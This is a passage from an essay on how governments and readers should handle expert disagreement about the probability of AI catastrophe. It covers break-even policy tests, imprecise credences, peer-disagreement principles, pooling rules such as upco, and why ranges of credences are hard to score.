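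A good track record doesn't help much either, because it is weak evidence of whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other never goes below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

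Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their risk estimates. They conclude that governments should reject limits on AI development and adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

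In terms of the break-even test, this condition sets the lower probability close to zero, so it is about as strict as including the researchers who answered 0% in the panel. For cheap measures, though, a government does not need a justified estimate of the risk. It needs to judge only that the risk is above, say, 0.05%, which it can do without knowing whether the risk is 0.1% or 25%.

A reader commenting under the essay replies that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. The reader also asks why policies shouldn't have to be helpful on balance if the risk is high, which seems a fair demand. Doing nothing is acceptable if the risk is negligible but a very bad policy if it is 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer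 that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else could put the burden on the companies.

### Precaution without a veto

The philosopher Martin Peterson interprets the precautionary principle as advice about what to believe. His interpretation includes an "ecumenical principle", under which policymakers should consider every expert's view, not only the most influential ones. They must believe what all the experts believe, may believe what some of them believe, and must not believe what none of them believes. Peterson applies this rule to plain beliefs instead of probabilities because an average of the experts' probabilities would look more precise than the evidence allows.

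Lee Elkin replies that this is a reason to avoid averaging probabilities, not to avoid using them. If one medical expert gives a treatment a 0.3 chance of working and another gives it 0.9, the average of 0.6 implies that it probably works, which the evidence doesn't establish. Elkin would have policymakers use the set {0.3, 0.9} instead. He adds that Peterson's rule lets policymakers side with the more influential expert, which the ecumenical principle was supposed to prevent.

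Elkin's principle also concerns belief, and he largely leaves the choice of action to others, though he suggests two cautious rules. One is Γ-maximin, the worst-case rule, which can let the most alarmed expert dictate policy. The other permits an option only if every expert ranks it best. Elkin calls this maximality, but it is much stricter than the usual rule of that name. Since A, B and C each favour a different option, it would rule out the safeguard, the pause and doing nothing.

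The break-even test has a similar weakness if a government treats it as a condition for acting. Suppose the safeguard breaks even when D has a probability of 0.02. If 99 experts give D a probability of 0.05 and one gives it zero, that one expert could block the safeguard. The test would also unfairly favor inaction, because doing nothing lacks unanimous support too.

The test is better used to sort measures. A government can adopt those that pass without settling the dispute about P(doom). For the rest, it can ask how many experts give a probability above the break-even point. At least half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 answered 5% or more, so at least half should favour the safeguard if they accept its assumed cost and effect. A government that acts on this should state that it has chosen which experts to trust.

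### Disagreement about what a policy does

So far, the experts have differed only about p. In reality, they also disagree about cost, effectiveness and how bad the outcome would be. The condition for each expert i is then

pᵢ × rᵢ × Lᵢ > cᵢ,

and the person with the lowest probability need not be the hardest to satisfy. Suppose A thinks the reporting rule removes 10% of the risk, while C thinks it removes 0.01%, because C expects a dangerous AI system to give no warning that anyone could report. With L = 100 and c = 0.005, the rule is worth 0.01 to A and only 0.0025 to C. A supports it and C opposes it, even though C is 250 times as worried.

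Arguments about existing proposals are often about r. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei for comparing outside monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision, since bank regulators are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. On this view, voluntary monitoring may remove almost no risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best practices Anthropic wants other companies to copy "woefully inadequate". How a government carries out a law also matters. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, examines the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53.

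A policy can also increase the risk, which makes r negative. Suppose a pause removes 80% of the risk if other countries also stop, but doubles the risk if development moves somewhere less careful. If q is the probability of such a move, the expected value of r is 0.8(1 − q) − q. This is negative when q exceeds about 44%, and the pause is then unjustified at any value of p. At q = 0.6, the pause raises C's probability of catastrophe by 0.07 and A's by less than 0.0003, so C, the more worried expert, has the stronger reason to oppose it.

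Amodei makes a version of this argument when he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions to increase existential risk. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues in response that slowing US companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger, so a high P(doom) is not yet enough to justify a pause in one country.

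Legislation could also increase the risk if it replaced state rules with weaker federal ones. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to, and Mowshowitz agrees when it comes to the most advanced models.

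Another problem is that p should be the probability of catastrophe if the government does nothing new, but an expert's P(doom) usually includes a guess about what governments will do. Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The probability of disaster is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 2% without mandatory testing and 0.1% with it, and is 95% sure that governments will require testing. Her P(doom) is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%. If testing is justified only if p is above 1%, an official who used her published figure would count her as an opponent, although she is in favour. Surveys would be more useful for policy if they asked experts for the risk both with and without the policy.

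### Measures that opponents both support

The surest way to find out whether people agree on a policy is to ask them about it directly. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with some of the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

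Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists policies that both sides support. They agree that developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training, and that whistleblowers should have stronger protection. They also agree that governments should build their own technical expertise and that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure or weapons.

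The statement does not call for a pause or for a power to block training. In August 2026, two of its signatories, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, helped write the proposals for pacing US development, the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The agreement therefore stops about where the break-even test would suggest. But it is among half a dozen people who chose to look for common ground, and the statement gives no probabilities of catastrophe.

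Field surveyed more people but asked about attitudes instead of laws. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether others overstate catastrophic risks, while industry respondents averaged 3.57. The two groups were much closer on whether technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, at 4.71 and 3.71. Both mostly disagreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, at 2.14 and 1.86, and only 17% of the whole sample agreed. Both groups thus supported safety work in general, despite their wide disagreement about the danger. There was little consensus, either between the professional groups or within them, on how soon anyone should build AI that surpasses the best human scientists.

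## Whether learning of the disagreement should make your own credence imprecise

A set of probabilities can describe a panel's disagreement even if every member keeps a single exact credence. What one person should believe after hearing the panel is a separate question. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) makes this distinction, treating pooling as a way to represent a group's opinion that does not presuppose that any member ought to revise theirs.

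Suppose B learns A's and C's credences. There are four main ways to respond.

| Response | B's new credence in D |
|---|---|
| Keep the old view | 0.05 |
| Move to the equal-weight average | 0.100 |
| Treat the reports as evidence and update by Bayes' rule | One number, which depends on what B thinks of A and C |
| Adopt the panel's set | 0.001 to 0.25 |

### The case for adopting the set

Elkin and Wheeler discuss epistemic peers, people with the same evidence, expertise and reasoning ability. Many philosophers think that peers who disagree should give each other's views equal weight, but they differ over what this involves. Some think that the disagreement undermines both views, so both peers should suspend judgement until they have more evidence. Others think that the disagreement is useful information, so both should adopt the average of their credences.

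Elkin and Wheeler accept part of each side's view. Their Reasonable Range Principle requires a peer's new credence to lie between the lowest and highest credences in the group. This rules out the crude form of suspending judgement in which you adopt a credence of 1/2. If you give rain a probability of 0.8 and your peer gives it 0.9, neither of you should move to 0.5, because you agree that rain is much more likely than not. For the same reason, the disagreement between A, B and C gives none of them a reason to think that D has an even chance.

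But they also think that a disagreement can properly leave people less sure, which an average does not show. If B moves to 0.100, B has the same credence in D as somebody who reached 0.100 alone and never met anyone who disagreed. The set represents the added uncertainty and preserves what the peers agree on, including any shared judgements of irrelevance.

Their main argument for the set uses betting prices. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.40 and another gives it 0.55. The second would pay up to 55 cents for a contract that pays 1 euro if it rains. She learns that an equally competent colleague would pay no more than 40 cents, which is a sign that she may be paying too much, so she should lower her buying price to 40 cents. He learns that she would not sell for less than 55 cents, so he should raise his selling price to 55 cents. Both now have a buying price of 40 cents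 and a selling price of 55 cents, which correspond to the lower and upper probabilities of the set. A forecaster who keeps her old price treats her colleague's opinion as irrelevant, which makes no sense if he is a peer.

This is a good argument against ignoring a peer, but a weaker one for adopting a set of probabilities. The forecaster at 0.40 learns from the same news that he may be missing a bargain at 45 cents. Somebody who took both warnings seriously could settle on one new price between 40 and 55 cents. To justify two prices, Elkin and Wheeler need the further premise that people should decline any trade their peers disagree about, a cautious policy that disagreement alone does not require. They also accept that the number of peers on each side can matter, since a single outlier who faces nine peers in agreement may reasonably join them. Even on their view, therefore, an AI researcher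 who reads a survey with answers from 0% to 100% need not adopt that whole range.

### Whether agreement can take you outside the range

The range principle conflicts with Christensen's case of a doctor who is 97% sure that a dose is correct and becomes more confident when a colleague reports being 96% sure. Elkin and Wheeler think this increase in confidence is unreasonable, because the colleague sees a slightly greater chance of error than the doctor does.

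Easwaran and colleagues agree with Christensen. In one of their examples, two people watch a horse race, and each is 80% sure that the same horse won. If each thinks the other is more likely to report 80% when that horse has won than when it has lost, Bayes' rule requires both to become more confident on learning the other's credence. The range principle forbids any change, because the range contains only 80%.

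The spectators have separate evidence, whereas Elkin and Wheeler's peers share theirs, but people who share evidence can still make separate mistakes. If two doctors work from the same patient's chart and do the arithmetic independently, their agreement is evidence that neither made a mistake.

Suppose two weather forecasters have the same data, which they know support rain to a degree of either 0.6 or 0.4, and each is 75% sure of having read the data correctly. If both favour 0.6, each starts with a credence in rain of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. When they find that they agree, their odds on the 0.6 reading rise from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, and their credence in rain rises to 0.58. This is outside the range of their initial credences, which were both 0.55, but no amount of agreement could take it above 0.6. The range principle therefore seems a fair rule of thumb when people are likely to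 share their mistakes, but not a general requirement.

### The Bayesian reply

The strongest reply to Elkin and Wheeler is that an expert's report is an event like any other, so a person can update on it by Bayes' rule. A minister who hears from A, B and C should become more worried if she thinks this combination of answers is more probable given D, and should keep her old credence if she thinks it equally probable either way. If C had said 0.99, the likelihood ratio might have been different, but she would still have one number. No amount of disagreement can make a precise credence imprecise if the person already had a precise probability for every combination of reports.

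Averaging is a poor substitute for this calculation. When it is done one expert at a time, the result depends on the order, as it does with geometric pooling. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, somebody at 0.3 who meets a peer at 0.5 and then one at 0.8 ends at 0.6, but meeting them in the reverse order gives 0.525.

Suppose you would adopt expert Q's credence if you heard only from Q, and expert R's if you heard only from R. A 1995 theorem by Philip Dawid and colleagues, which Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) discuss in *Updating on the evidence of others*, shows that you can then plan to average their credences after hearing both only if you are certain they will agree. After Q reports q, your credence is q. It must equal the credence you expect to have after also hearing from R, which is halfway between q and the figure you expect R to give. You must therefore expect R's figure to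 be q on average. By the same reasoning, if R reports r first, you must expect Q's figure to be r on average. If Q and R now stand for the two figures, it follows that E[QR] = E[Q²] = E[R²], so E[(Q − R)²] = 0, which means you are certain the figures will match. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who only partly trusts each expert, as most people would with P(doom).

### Multiplying the odds

Easwaran and colleagues propose a simpler rule called upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". One way to justify it is to assume that the chance of an expert reporting a credence of q is proportional to q if D is true and to 1 − q if D is false. The likelihood ratio is then q/(1 − q), the expert's own odds, so the listener multiplies their odds by the expert's odds for each report.

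Multiplying opinions works well when people have separate evidence. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, you and a friend start with no idea of a coin's bias, and each of you tosses it 20 times in private. You get 5 heads and your friend gets 15. Averaging your opinions about the bias gives a curve with two humps, one for each of you, although together you have seen 20 heads in 40 tosses. Multiplying your opinions gives the opinion you would have had if you had watched all 40 tosses.

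The rule gives a strange answer for A, B and C. A listener who starts at even odds multiplies them by 1/999, 1/19 and 1/3 and ends up with odds of 1 to 56,943, or a probability of about 0.002%. That is less than a fiftieth of the credence of A, the least worried of the three.

Like Dempster's rule, upco counts shared evidence again with every report. It assumes that the reports are independent conditional on whether D is true, so A's low figure counts as fresh evidence against D even after the listener has heard B's, although A and B doubt D for many of the same reasons.

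The rule also treats 0.5 as neutral and any lower report as evidence against D, so C's report of 0.25 cuts the listener's odds to a third, even though C is alarmed about AI. Easwaran and colleagues suggest correcting for shared background knowledge by dividing each expert's odds by the odds of the shared starting point. For example, if friends in Southern California all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time, a friend's report of 0.8 for Saturday should not change anyone's credence. When experts' evidence overlaps, they suggest raising the odds to a power below 1. If five opinions are worth three independent ones, the power is 3/5.

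We can combine both corrections. Let s be the odds of a starting point that the minister shares with the experts, let a, b and c be the experts' odds, and suppose that their three opinions are worth k independent ones. Then

new odds = s × [(a/s) × (b/s) × (c/s)]^(k/3).

| Shared starting credence | Worth one opinion (k = 1) | Worth two (k = 2) | Worth three (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.0007 | 0.00002 |
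| 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.147 |

With k = 1, the starting point cancels out and the result is the geometric pool. With k = 3, a lower starting point leads to a higher final credence, because B's and C's figures then count as evidence for D.

The experts may have started with different opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that this need not matter if the listener knows each expert's starting opinion, since the listener can then divide each one out separately. But if A has always been at 0.001 and C at 0.25, dividing out their starting opinions would leave nothing, so their reports would not move the minister. To learn anything from them, she would have to trust their judgement about where to start, which is what they disagree about.

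### How imprecision can return

The minister now needs values for k and for the starting point. Similarly, Weatherson (2024) uses three cases in *Mixing Expert Opinion* to argue that when a person defers to two experts, how that person should update depends on what they already believed about the relationship between the experts.

Suppose the minister thinks the starting point was somewhere between 0.01 and 0.10, and that the three opinions are worth between one and three independent ones. Each combination gives a single credence, and together they run from 0.0014 to 0.147. Her credence in D is therefore imprecise after she hears the experts, but the imprecision comes from her uncertainty about these two quantities rather than from the disagreement. If she were sure that the opinions were worth only one independent opinion (k = 1), she would have a single credence of 0.025 despite the same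 disagreement. If all three experts had instead said 0.05, the same uncertainty would have left her with a much wider range, from 0.012 to 0.59. Her range also need not match the panel's range of 0.001 to 0.25.

A defender of precise credences can object that a probability distribution over these possibilities would represent the minister's uncertainty just as well. If, having heard the reports, she thinks the six combinations in the table's last two rows equally likely, her credence is about 0.045. Her uncertainty about the experts still affects how she would respond to new information. She would move to 0.025 if she learned that the experts had all relied on the same papers, and to 0.147 if she learned that they had worked independently from a starting point of 0.01. This also weakens Elkin and Wheeler's complaint about precise middle values, because her full probability function includes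 her opinions about the experts and so represents her doubts, even though the number 0.045 alone does not.

But she needs a reason to think the six combinations equally likely, because other weights could put her credence almost anywhere between 0.0014 and 0.147. Easwaran and colleagues hold that updating by Bayes' rule is correct for people who already have the necessary conditional credences, but doubt that real people do. For example, if you have just met a professor from a distant university, you can't have had credences about that person's opinions before meeting them. Even with only two propositions and two peers who report in tenths, a complete prior has to cover more than 300,000 possibilities.

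Using a set still requires such choices. Somebody had to choose 0.01 and 0.10 as the limits, and allowing a starting point of 0.5 would reduce the lower bound to 0.00002. But the minister makes fewer of them, because she doesn't have to assign weights to the possibilities inside the limits. The drawbacks are that the range may be too wide to settle a decision and that sets lead to difficulties such as Elga's pair of bets.

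### White's objections and Joyce's reply

The philosopher James Joyce, quoted by Elga, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Roger White argues that they misrepresent such evidence and can keep people from using good evidence.

White's charge of misstatement starts from the idea that if you have no more reason to believe X than its negation, a credence of 1/2 expresses that balance exactly. Joyce's side answers that a credence of 1/2 doesn't show how much you know, since you would have the same credence in heads for a coin you know to be fair and for a coin you know nothing about. But a person with precise credences can still treat the two coins differently. After ten heads in a row, their credence in heads on the next toss stays at 1/2 for the fair coin, but rises to 11/12 for the unknown coin if they began with an even spread of credence over its possible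 biases. However, that even spread also gives every possible number of heads in ten tosses a probability of exactly 1/11, which is a very definite opinion for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

Symmetry helps even less with experts, because the result depends on how the minister groups them. If she has no more reason to trust one expert than another, she might weight them equally and reach 0.100. But she could also divide them into an unworried camp, A and B, and a worried camp, C. If she has no more reason to trust one camp than the other, she would give C half the weight and reach 0.138.

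White's charge of waste comes from his coin puzzle, in which dilation seems to make you throw away your knowledge that a coin is fair after you learn something irrelevant. Joyce, like Pedersen and Wheeler, denies that what you learn is irrelevant. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account still leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the principle of reflection. If Topey is right, defenders of Joyce's account would have to reject that principle or accept precise credences in White's case.

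Whatever the right answer to the puzzle, somebody who adopts a panel's whole range without asking who is on it does waste information. Suppose your credence in D is 0.05 and a stranger tells you 0.99. If you think there is at most a 1% chance that you should adopt the stranger's figure, your credence should range only from 0.05 to about 0.059. Adopting the range from 0.05 to 0.99 would ignore what you know about the stranger.

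### What kind of disagreement AI risk involves

Some disagreements between people with the same evidence are easy to handle with precise credences. Christensen imagines friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, $43 each and $45 each. The bill has one correct answer, the friends make their mistakes independently, and they know roughly how often they make them. If each is right 95% of the time, each answer has a probability of about 49% once they learn that they disagree, so neither friend needs an imprecise credence.

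People with the same evidence can also disagree about how much weight it deserves. Weber (2021), in *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, gives the example of two historians who study the same data. One concludes that Julius Caesar would have ruined the Roman Empire if he had lived another ten or twenty years, and the other concludes the opposite. On the view Weber discusses, each should learn that the data never justified a confident answer. Bayes' rule takes a person's prior as given, so it can't by itself correct an unreasonable prior. Weber thinks that people in this position should suspend judgement, and that imprecise probabilities are a good way to represent suspended judgement.

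A Bayesian could reply that a careful historian would have allowed for the chance of misreading the data, as the weather forecasters did. But the forecasters knew the two possible readings and their own accuracy. Nobody has comparable figures for historians or for people who assess arguments about AI.

Experts disagree about AI risk mostly because they weigh arguments differently. The two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, for example, came to understand each other's case well but remained far apart. Some of the wider disagreement comes from private evidence, since researchers inside AI companies see test results that others don't, and a listener should treat their reports partly as evidence about those results. For the rest, we can't check the experts' answers against known correct ones to learn whose judgement is reliable. A person who hears the experts can reasonably hold an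 imprecise credence in D if they have no settled view of the experts' judgement, and a precise one if they do, even after hearing both 0.1% and 25%.

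## Whether a set reports the disagreement more faithfully than an average

Readers of a report on a panel's opinions need to know how far apart the experts are, how many hold each view, whether the views form clusters, and why they disagree. The person writing the report doesn't need to choose a policy or settle on their own credence.

Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, distinguishes a summary of what a group's members think from a summary of what they know between them. Suppose two historians search different archives for a pair of documents that together would prove a controversial theory. Each finds one document and doubts that the other historian has found the second, so both think the theory improbable. A low figure correctly summarises their opinions, although a short conversation would make both of them nearly certain it was true. No summary of their credences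 in the theory, whether an average or a set, would reveal this. The formats below all summarise what experts think.

### Four panels with the same average

Here are four invented panels of 100 experts.

| Answers | Average | Median | Middle half of answers | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 say 1% and 50 say 19% | 10% | 10% | 1% to 19% | 1% to 19% |
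| Spread evenly from 1% to 19% | 10% | 10% | 5.5% to 14.5% | 1% to 19% |
| 90 say 1% and 10 say 91% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% to 91% |

The headline "experts put the risk at 10%" would fit all four panels, but it describes the experts' opinions only in the first. In the second, every expert's estimate is nine percentage points away from 10%.

Pettigrew does not think it matters if a group's credence matches nobody's. In his example, three climate scientists give a large rise in sea level probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. A group credence of 0.21 seems acceptable, even though all three agree that the probability is not exactly 0.21. If the group's credence function had to share every feature that its members' functions share, it would have to be identical to one of them. This is a fair defence of a group acting on an average, but 10% is still a misleading description of the people in the group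 unless the spread is reported with it.

Pettigrew also argues that somebody who asks how confident the scientific community is wants one number, so a list of every scientist's credence does not answer the question. But anyone who asks this assumes that the community has a single degree of confidence. For the second panel, a more informative answer would be that the community is split.

The set does better than the average here because it shows that the experts on the first panel agree with each other and those on the other panels don't. The hull can't distinguish the second panel from the third, though the set of the experts' own functions can. The median and the middle half distinguish those two panels but don't show the ten very worried experts on the fourth.

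| Format | Range | How many hold each view | Clusters | Why people differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No | No | No | No |
| Median with quantiles | Without the extremes | Roughly | Sometimes | No |
| Histogram | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a suitable scale | No |
| Convex hull | Yes | No | No | In part |
| Experts' functions only | Yes | No | Gaps, but not sizes | In part |
| Two separate positions | Only if stated for each | Only with head counts | Assumes two | Yes |

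A set of probability functions partly captures the experts' reasons, because each function covers more than D. One expert might reach a 1% credence in D by giving superhuman AI a 2% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Another might be certain that it will arrive and give it a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both learned that it had arrived, the first would move to 50% and the second would stay at 1%. A histogram of credences in D would put these two experts in the same bar, but their full probability functions show the difference. The functions don't show the arguments behind the numbers.

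A written account of two positions can include those arguments, though it may exaggerate the division. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives quartiles for the 2022 forecasting tournament's estimates of extinction from AI by 2100. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' upper quartile was 1%. At least a quarter of the AI experts were therefore below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, which reporting only the two medians would leave out. The essay also cites a follow-up study that traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Such differences can be explained in a few sentences but not in a table of probabilities.

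### Losing the head count

A set does not record how many experts hold each probability, so 99 experts at 1% and one at 50% produce the same set as one at 1% and 99 at 50%. The averages differ widely, at about 1.5% and 49.5%. Most readers would want to know whether one expert or nearly all of them gave the higher estimate, and here the average gives them a better idea than the set does.

Levi defends sets as common ground for an inquiry, but that doesn't justify using a set to describe the disagreement, because a description of the disagreement has to include how many people are on each side.

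Adding a histogram solves the problem for D. If the report also lists each expert's opinions on related questions, readers have the whole profile and can work out the set, the average or any other summary from it. The set is then more a way of using the report than a format for reporting. Elkin and Pettigrew describe using it to check robustness. If a piece of evidence strongly supports a hypothesis under every compromise in the hull, the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's choice of weights.

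However, readers could easily misread the histogram. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, proposes a related model for one person's vague opinion, in which each probability function belongs to the set to some degree. An exact number can summarise the opinion's location and an interval its spread, so it may be worth giving both. Lyon stresses that the degree of membership is not the probability that a function is the right one. Similarly, a tall bar at 1% in a panel's histogram means that many people gave that answer, and a reader who takes the height of each bar as the probability that its answer is correct will get the average again.

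The head count also depends on whom the organisers asked. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a high P(doom) may draw people into forecasting. A histogram that accurately reports a panel's answers can therefore be a poor guide to what a broader group of experts would say.

### Which group figures are accurate

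One could instead judge a summary by how well it predicts the outcome. The Brier score does this for exact credences. If someone reports a probability of q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if D is true and q² if D is false. A person whose credence is p therefore expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The expected penalty is smallest only at q = p, so experts do best by reporting their actual credence. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. For example, B, whose credence is 0.05, expects a penalty of 0.0475 for reporting 0.05 and 0.0500 for reporting 0.10. Some plausible measures are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, B would do best to report 0.

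The formula also explains why a function is in the convex hull exactly when there is no alternative that every expert expects to be more accurate. Each expert expects a group figure to be more accurate the closer it is to their own credence. If the group of A, B and C reported 0.40, all three would expect 0.25 to be more accurate. If it reported 0.10, A and B would expect a slightly lower figure to be more accurate and C a slightly higher one, so there is no figure that all three would expect to be an improvement. When there are several outcomes, any function outside the hull is further from every expert than the nearest point of the hull is. Pettigrew proves the result for all continuous, strictly proper measures that add up the inaccuracy of each credence.

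This test applies to single credence functions. Every probability from 0.001 to 0.25 passes, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer 0.10 to 0.24. Pettigrew uses the theorem to argue that a group should adopt one weighted average, on the principle that a group can't adopt a credence function if all its members expect some other function to be more accurate. To show that the whole hull is a better report than one of its members, we would need a way to score sets.

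Accuracy gives some support to the equal-weight average in particular. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that its squared error equals the experts' mean squared error minus the variance of their answers. If D turns out false, A, B and C have a mean squared error of 0.0217, while their average has a squared error of 0.0101. If D turns out true, the figures are 0.821 and 0.809. Either way, the average beats an expert picked at random by 0.0116 on average, which is the variance of the three credences. This advantage grows as the experts disagree more, but so does the amount of information a reader misses by seeing only the average.

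### Why ranges are hard to score

Each member of a panel like A, B and C can get a Brier score. It is harder to score an expert who reports a range, or to compare the record of a panel's set with that of its average.

If we score a range by averaging the Brier penalties at its two ends, the range from 0.001 to 0.25 gets a penalty 0.0155 higher than its midpoint, 0.1255, whether D is true or false, so nobody who cared about the score would report the range. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler point out in *Scoring imprecise credences* that if we score only the midpoint, an exact 0.5 and the range from 0 to 1 get the same score, so a forecaster has no reason to report one rather than the other.

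Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that this problem can't be avoided. The reason is roughly geometric. Every report has two possible penalties, one if D is true and one if it is false. If no honest report is to be worse than another in both cases, a lower penalty in one case must come with a higher penalty in the other. Plotted on a graph, the pairs of penalties therefore lie along a single curve, and one number is enough to locate a report on it. But a range takes two numbers to describe, because its ends can vary separately. If small changes to a report make only small changes to its penalties, some different ranges must have the same pair of penalties, so the score can't favour the honest one.

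Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler extend this result and list the conditions that conflict once opinions can be ranges:

- Inaccuracy is a number.
- It depends only on the opinion and on what is true.
- Similar opinions are similarly inaccurate.
- If an opinion is acceptable, so is any other that is at least as accurate whatever happens.
- A rational person finds only their own opinion acceptable.

Abandoning the third condition would require jumps almost everywhere, not just at a few special opinions. Joyce would abandon the first, so that an imprecise opinion could have an imprecise degree of inaccuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler instead weaken the last, so that people must find their own opinion acceptable but may find others acceptable too. But they prove that, given a few further plausible conditions, every range must then get the same score as some exact number within it.

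Schoenfield (2017) argues in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* that people who base rationality on accuracy must deny that imprecise credences are ever required, and will struggle even to permit them. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree that accuracy gives no reason to be imprecise, but they think the quality of a person's evidence can give one.

The impossibility result is a serious problem for anyone who offers the set as a forecast, but it matters less for reporting what a panel believes. A panel that always forecast "0 to 1" would never be wrong, and no score with all the Brier score's desirable properties could compare it fairly with a panel that risked being wrong by giving a narrower range. "The experts' credences run from 0.001 to 0.25", however, is a statement about the experts, so it is true or false now, whatever happens with AI.

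### Paying for honest ranges

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, offer a partial solution to the problem. They first prove their own version of the impossibility, in which an honest report's expected score must be at least as good as any other report's under every probability in the forecaster's range. A forecaster whose only probability is 0.05 must not gain by reporting "0 to 1", and one whose range is 0 to 1 must not improve their expected score at 0.05 by reporting 0.05. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score at 0.05, and a similar argument applies to every other probability. Only a rule that gives all reports the same score can meet this requirement.

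In their solution, the person who will use the forecast to make a decision pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the benefits from that decision. If the forecaster knows that this decision-maker will weight the two ends of the range equally, the forecaster loses nothing by being honest, but reporting "0.001 to 0.25" earns the same as reporting "0.1255". So the decision-maker tells the forecaster only how likely each weighting is, and picks one at random after the forecaster has reported. If every weighting has some chance of being picked, an honest report is strictly better for the forecaster than any other, except that reporting a set's convex hull earns the same as reporting the set itself.

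That exception matters for a faithful report because the method would treat "1% or 19%" as the same opinion as "anywhere from 1% to 19%". The method also requires the best decision to change with every change in probability, which rules out a regulator who can only license or refuse. Forecasters must also value each possible payment using the same weighting as the decision-maker. Suppose a forecaster's range is 0.001 to 0.25 but they would bet at its midpoint. If the payments follow the Brier score, they would expect to earn most by reporting the single number 0.1255. Like bets on D, the method fails for extinction, though it could work for questions about AI incidents.

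Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep an ordinary strictly proper score and ask which exact forecasts a person with a set of probabilities would find acceptable. The answer depends on how the person makes decisions:

| Decision rule | Acceptable forecasts if the set is {0.01, 0.19} |
|---|---|
| E-admissibility | 0.01 and 0.19 |
| Maximality | Everything from 0.01 to 0.19 |
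| Γ-maximin, with the Brier score | 0.19 |

An expert who follows E-admissibility could therefore reveal their exact set, including any gaps, by listing every forecast they would be willing to submit. But the score doesn't reward them for making the list complete.

The last row suggests that asking for one number in a survey may distort opinions. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who guards against the worst case submits the number in their range closest to 0.5, which for a small risk is the top of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar effect with the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero to something that happens. If they are right, some published estimates that look like best guesses are actually upper bounds.

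The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, so that it did not have to wait for long-run questions to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that if anyone repeated the exercise, participants would see the published medians as an obvious answer to copy. Their reported opinions would then be closer together than their real ones, and neither a set nor a histogram could recover the missing disagreement.

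### How people read ranges and conflicting experts

A format can contain the right information and still mislead readers. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of how people think values are distributed within a numerical range. Interpretations varied widely. People were more likely to picture a rough bell curve if they were better with numbers or if the range came with a best estimate. Simple graphs reduced the variation. The studies concerned forecasts, not panels, but they suggest that "10%, with a range of 1% to 19%" would lead many readers to picture most experts near 10%, even if the panel was split, with all 100 experts at either 1% or 19%.

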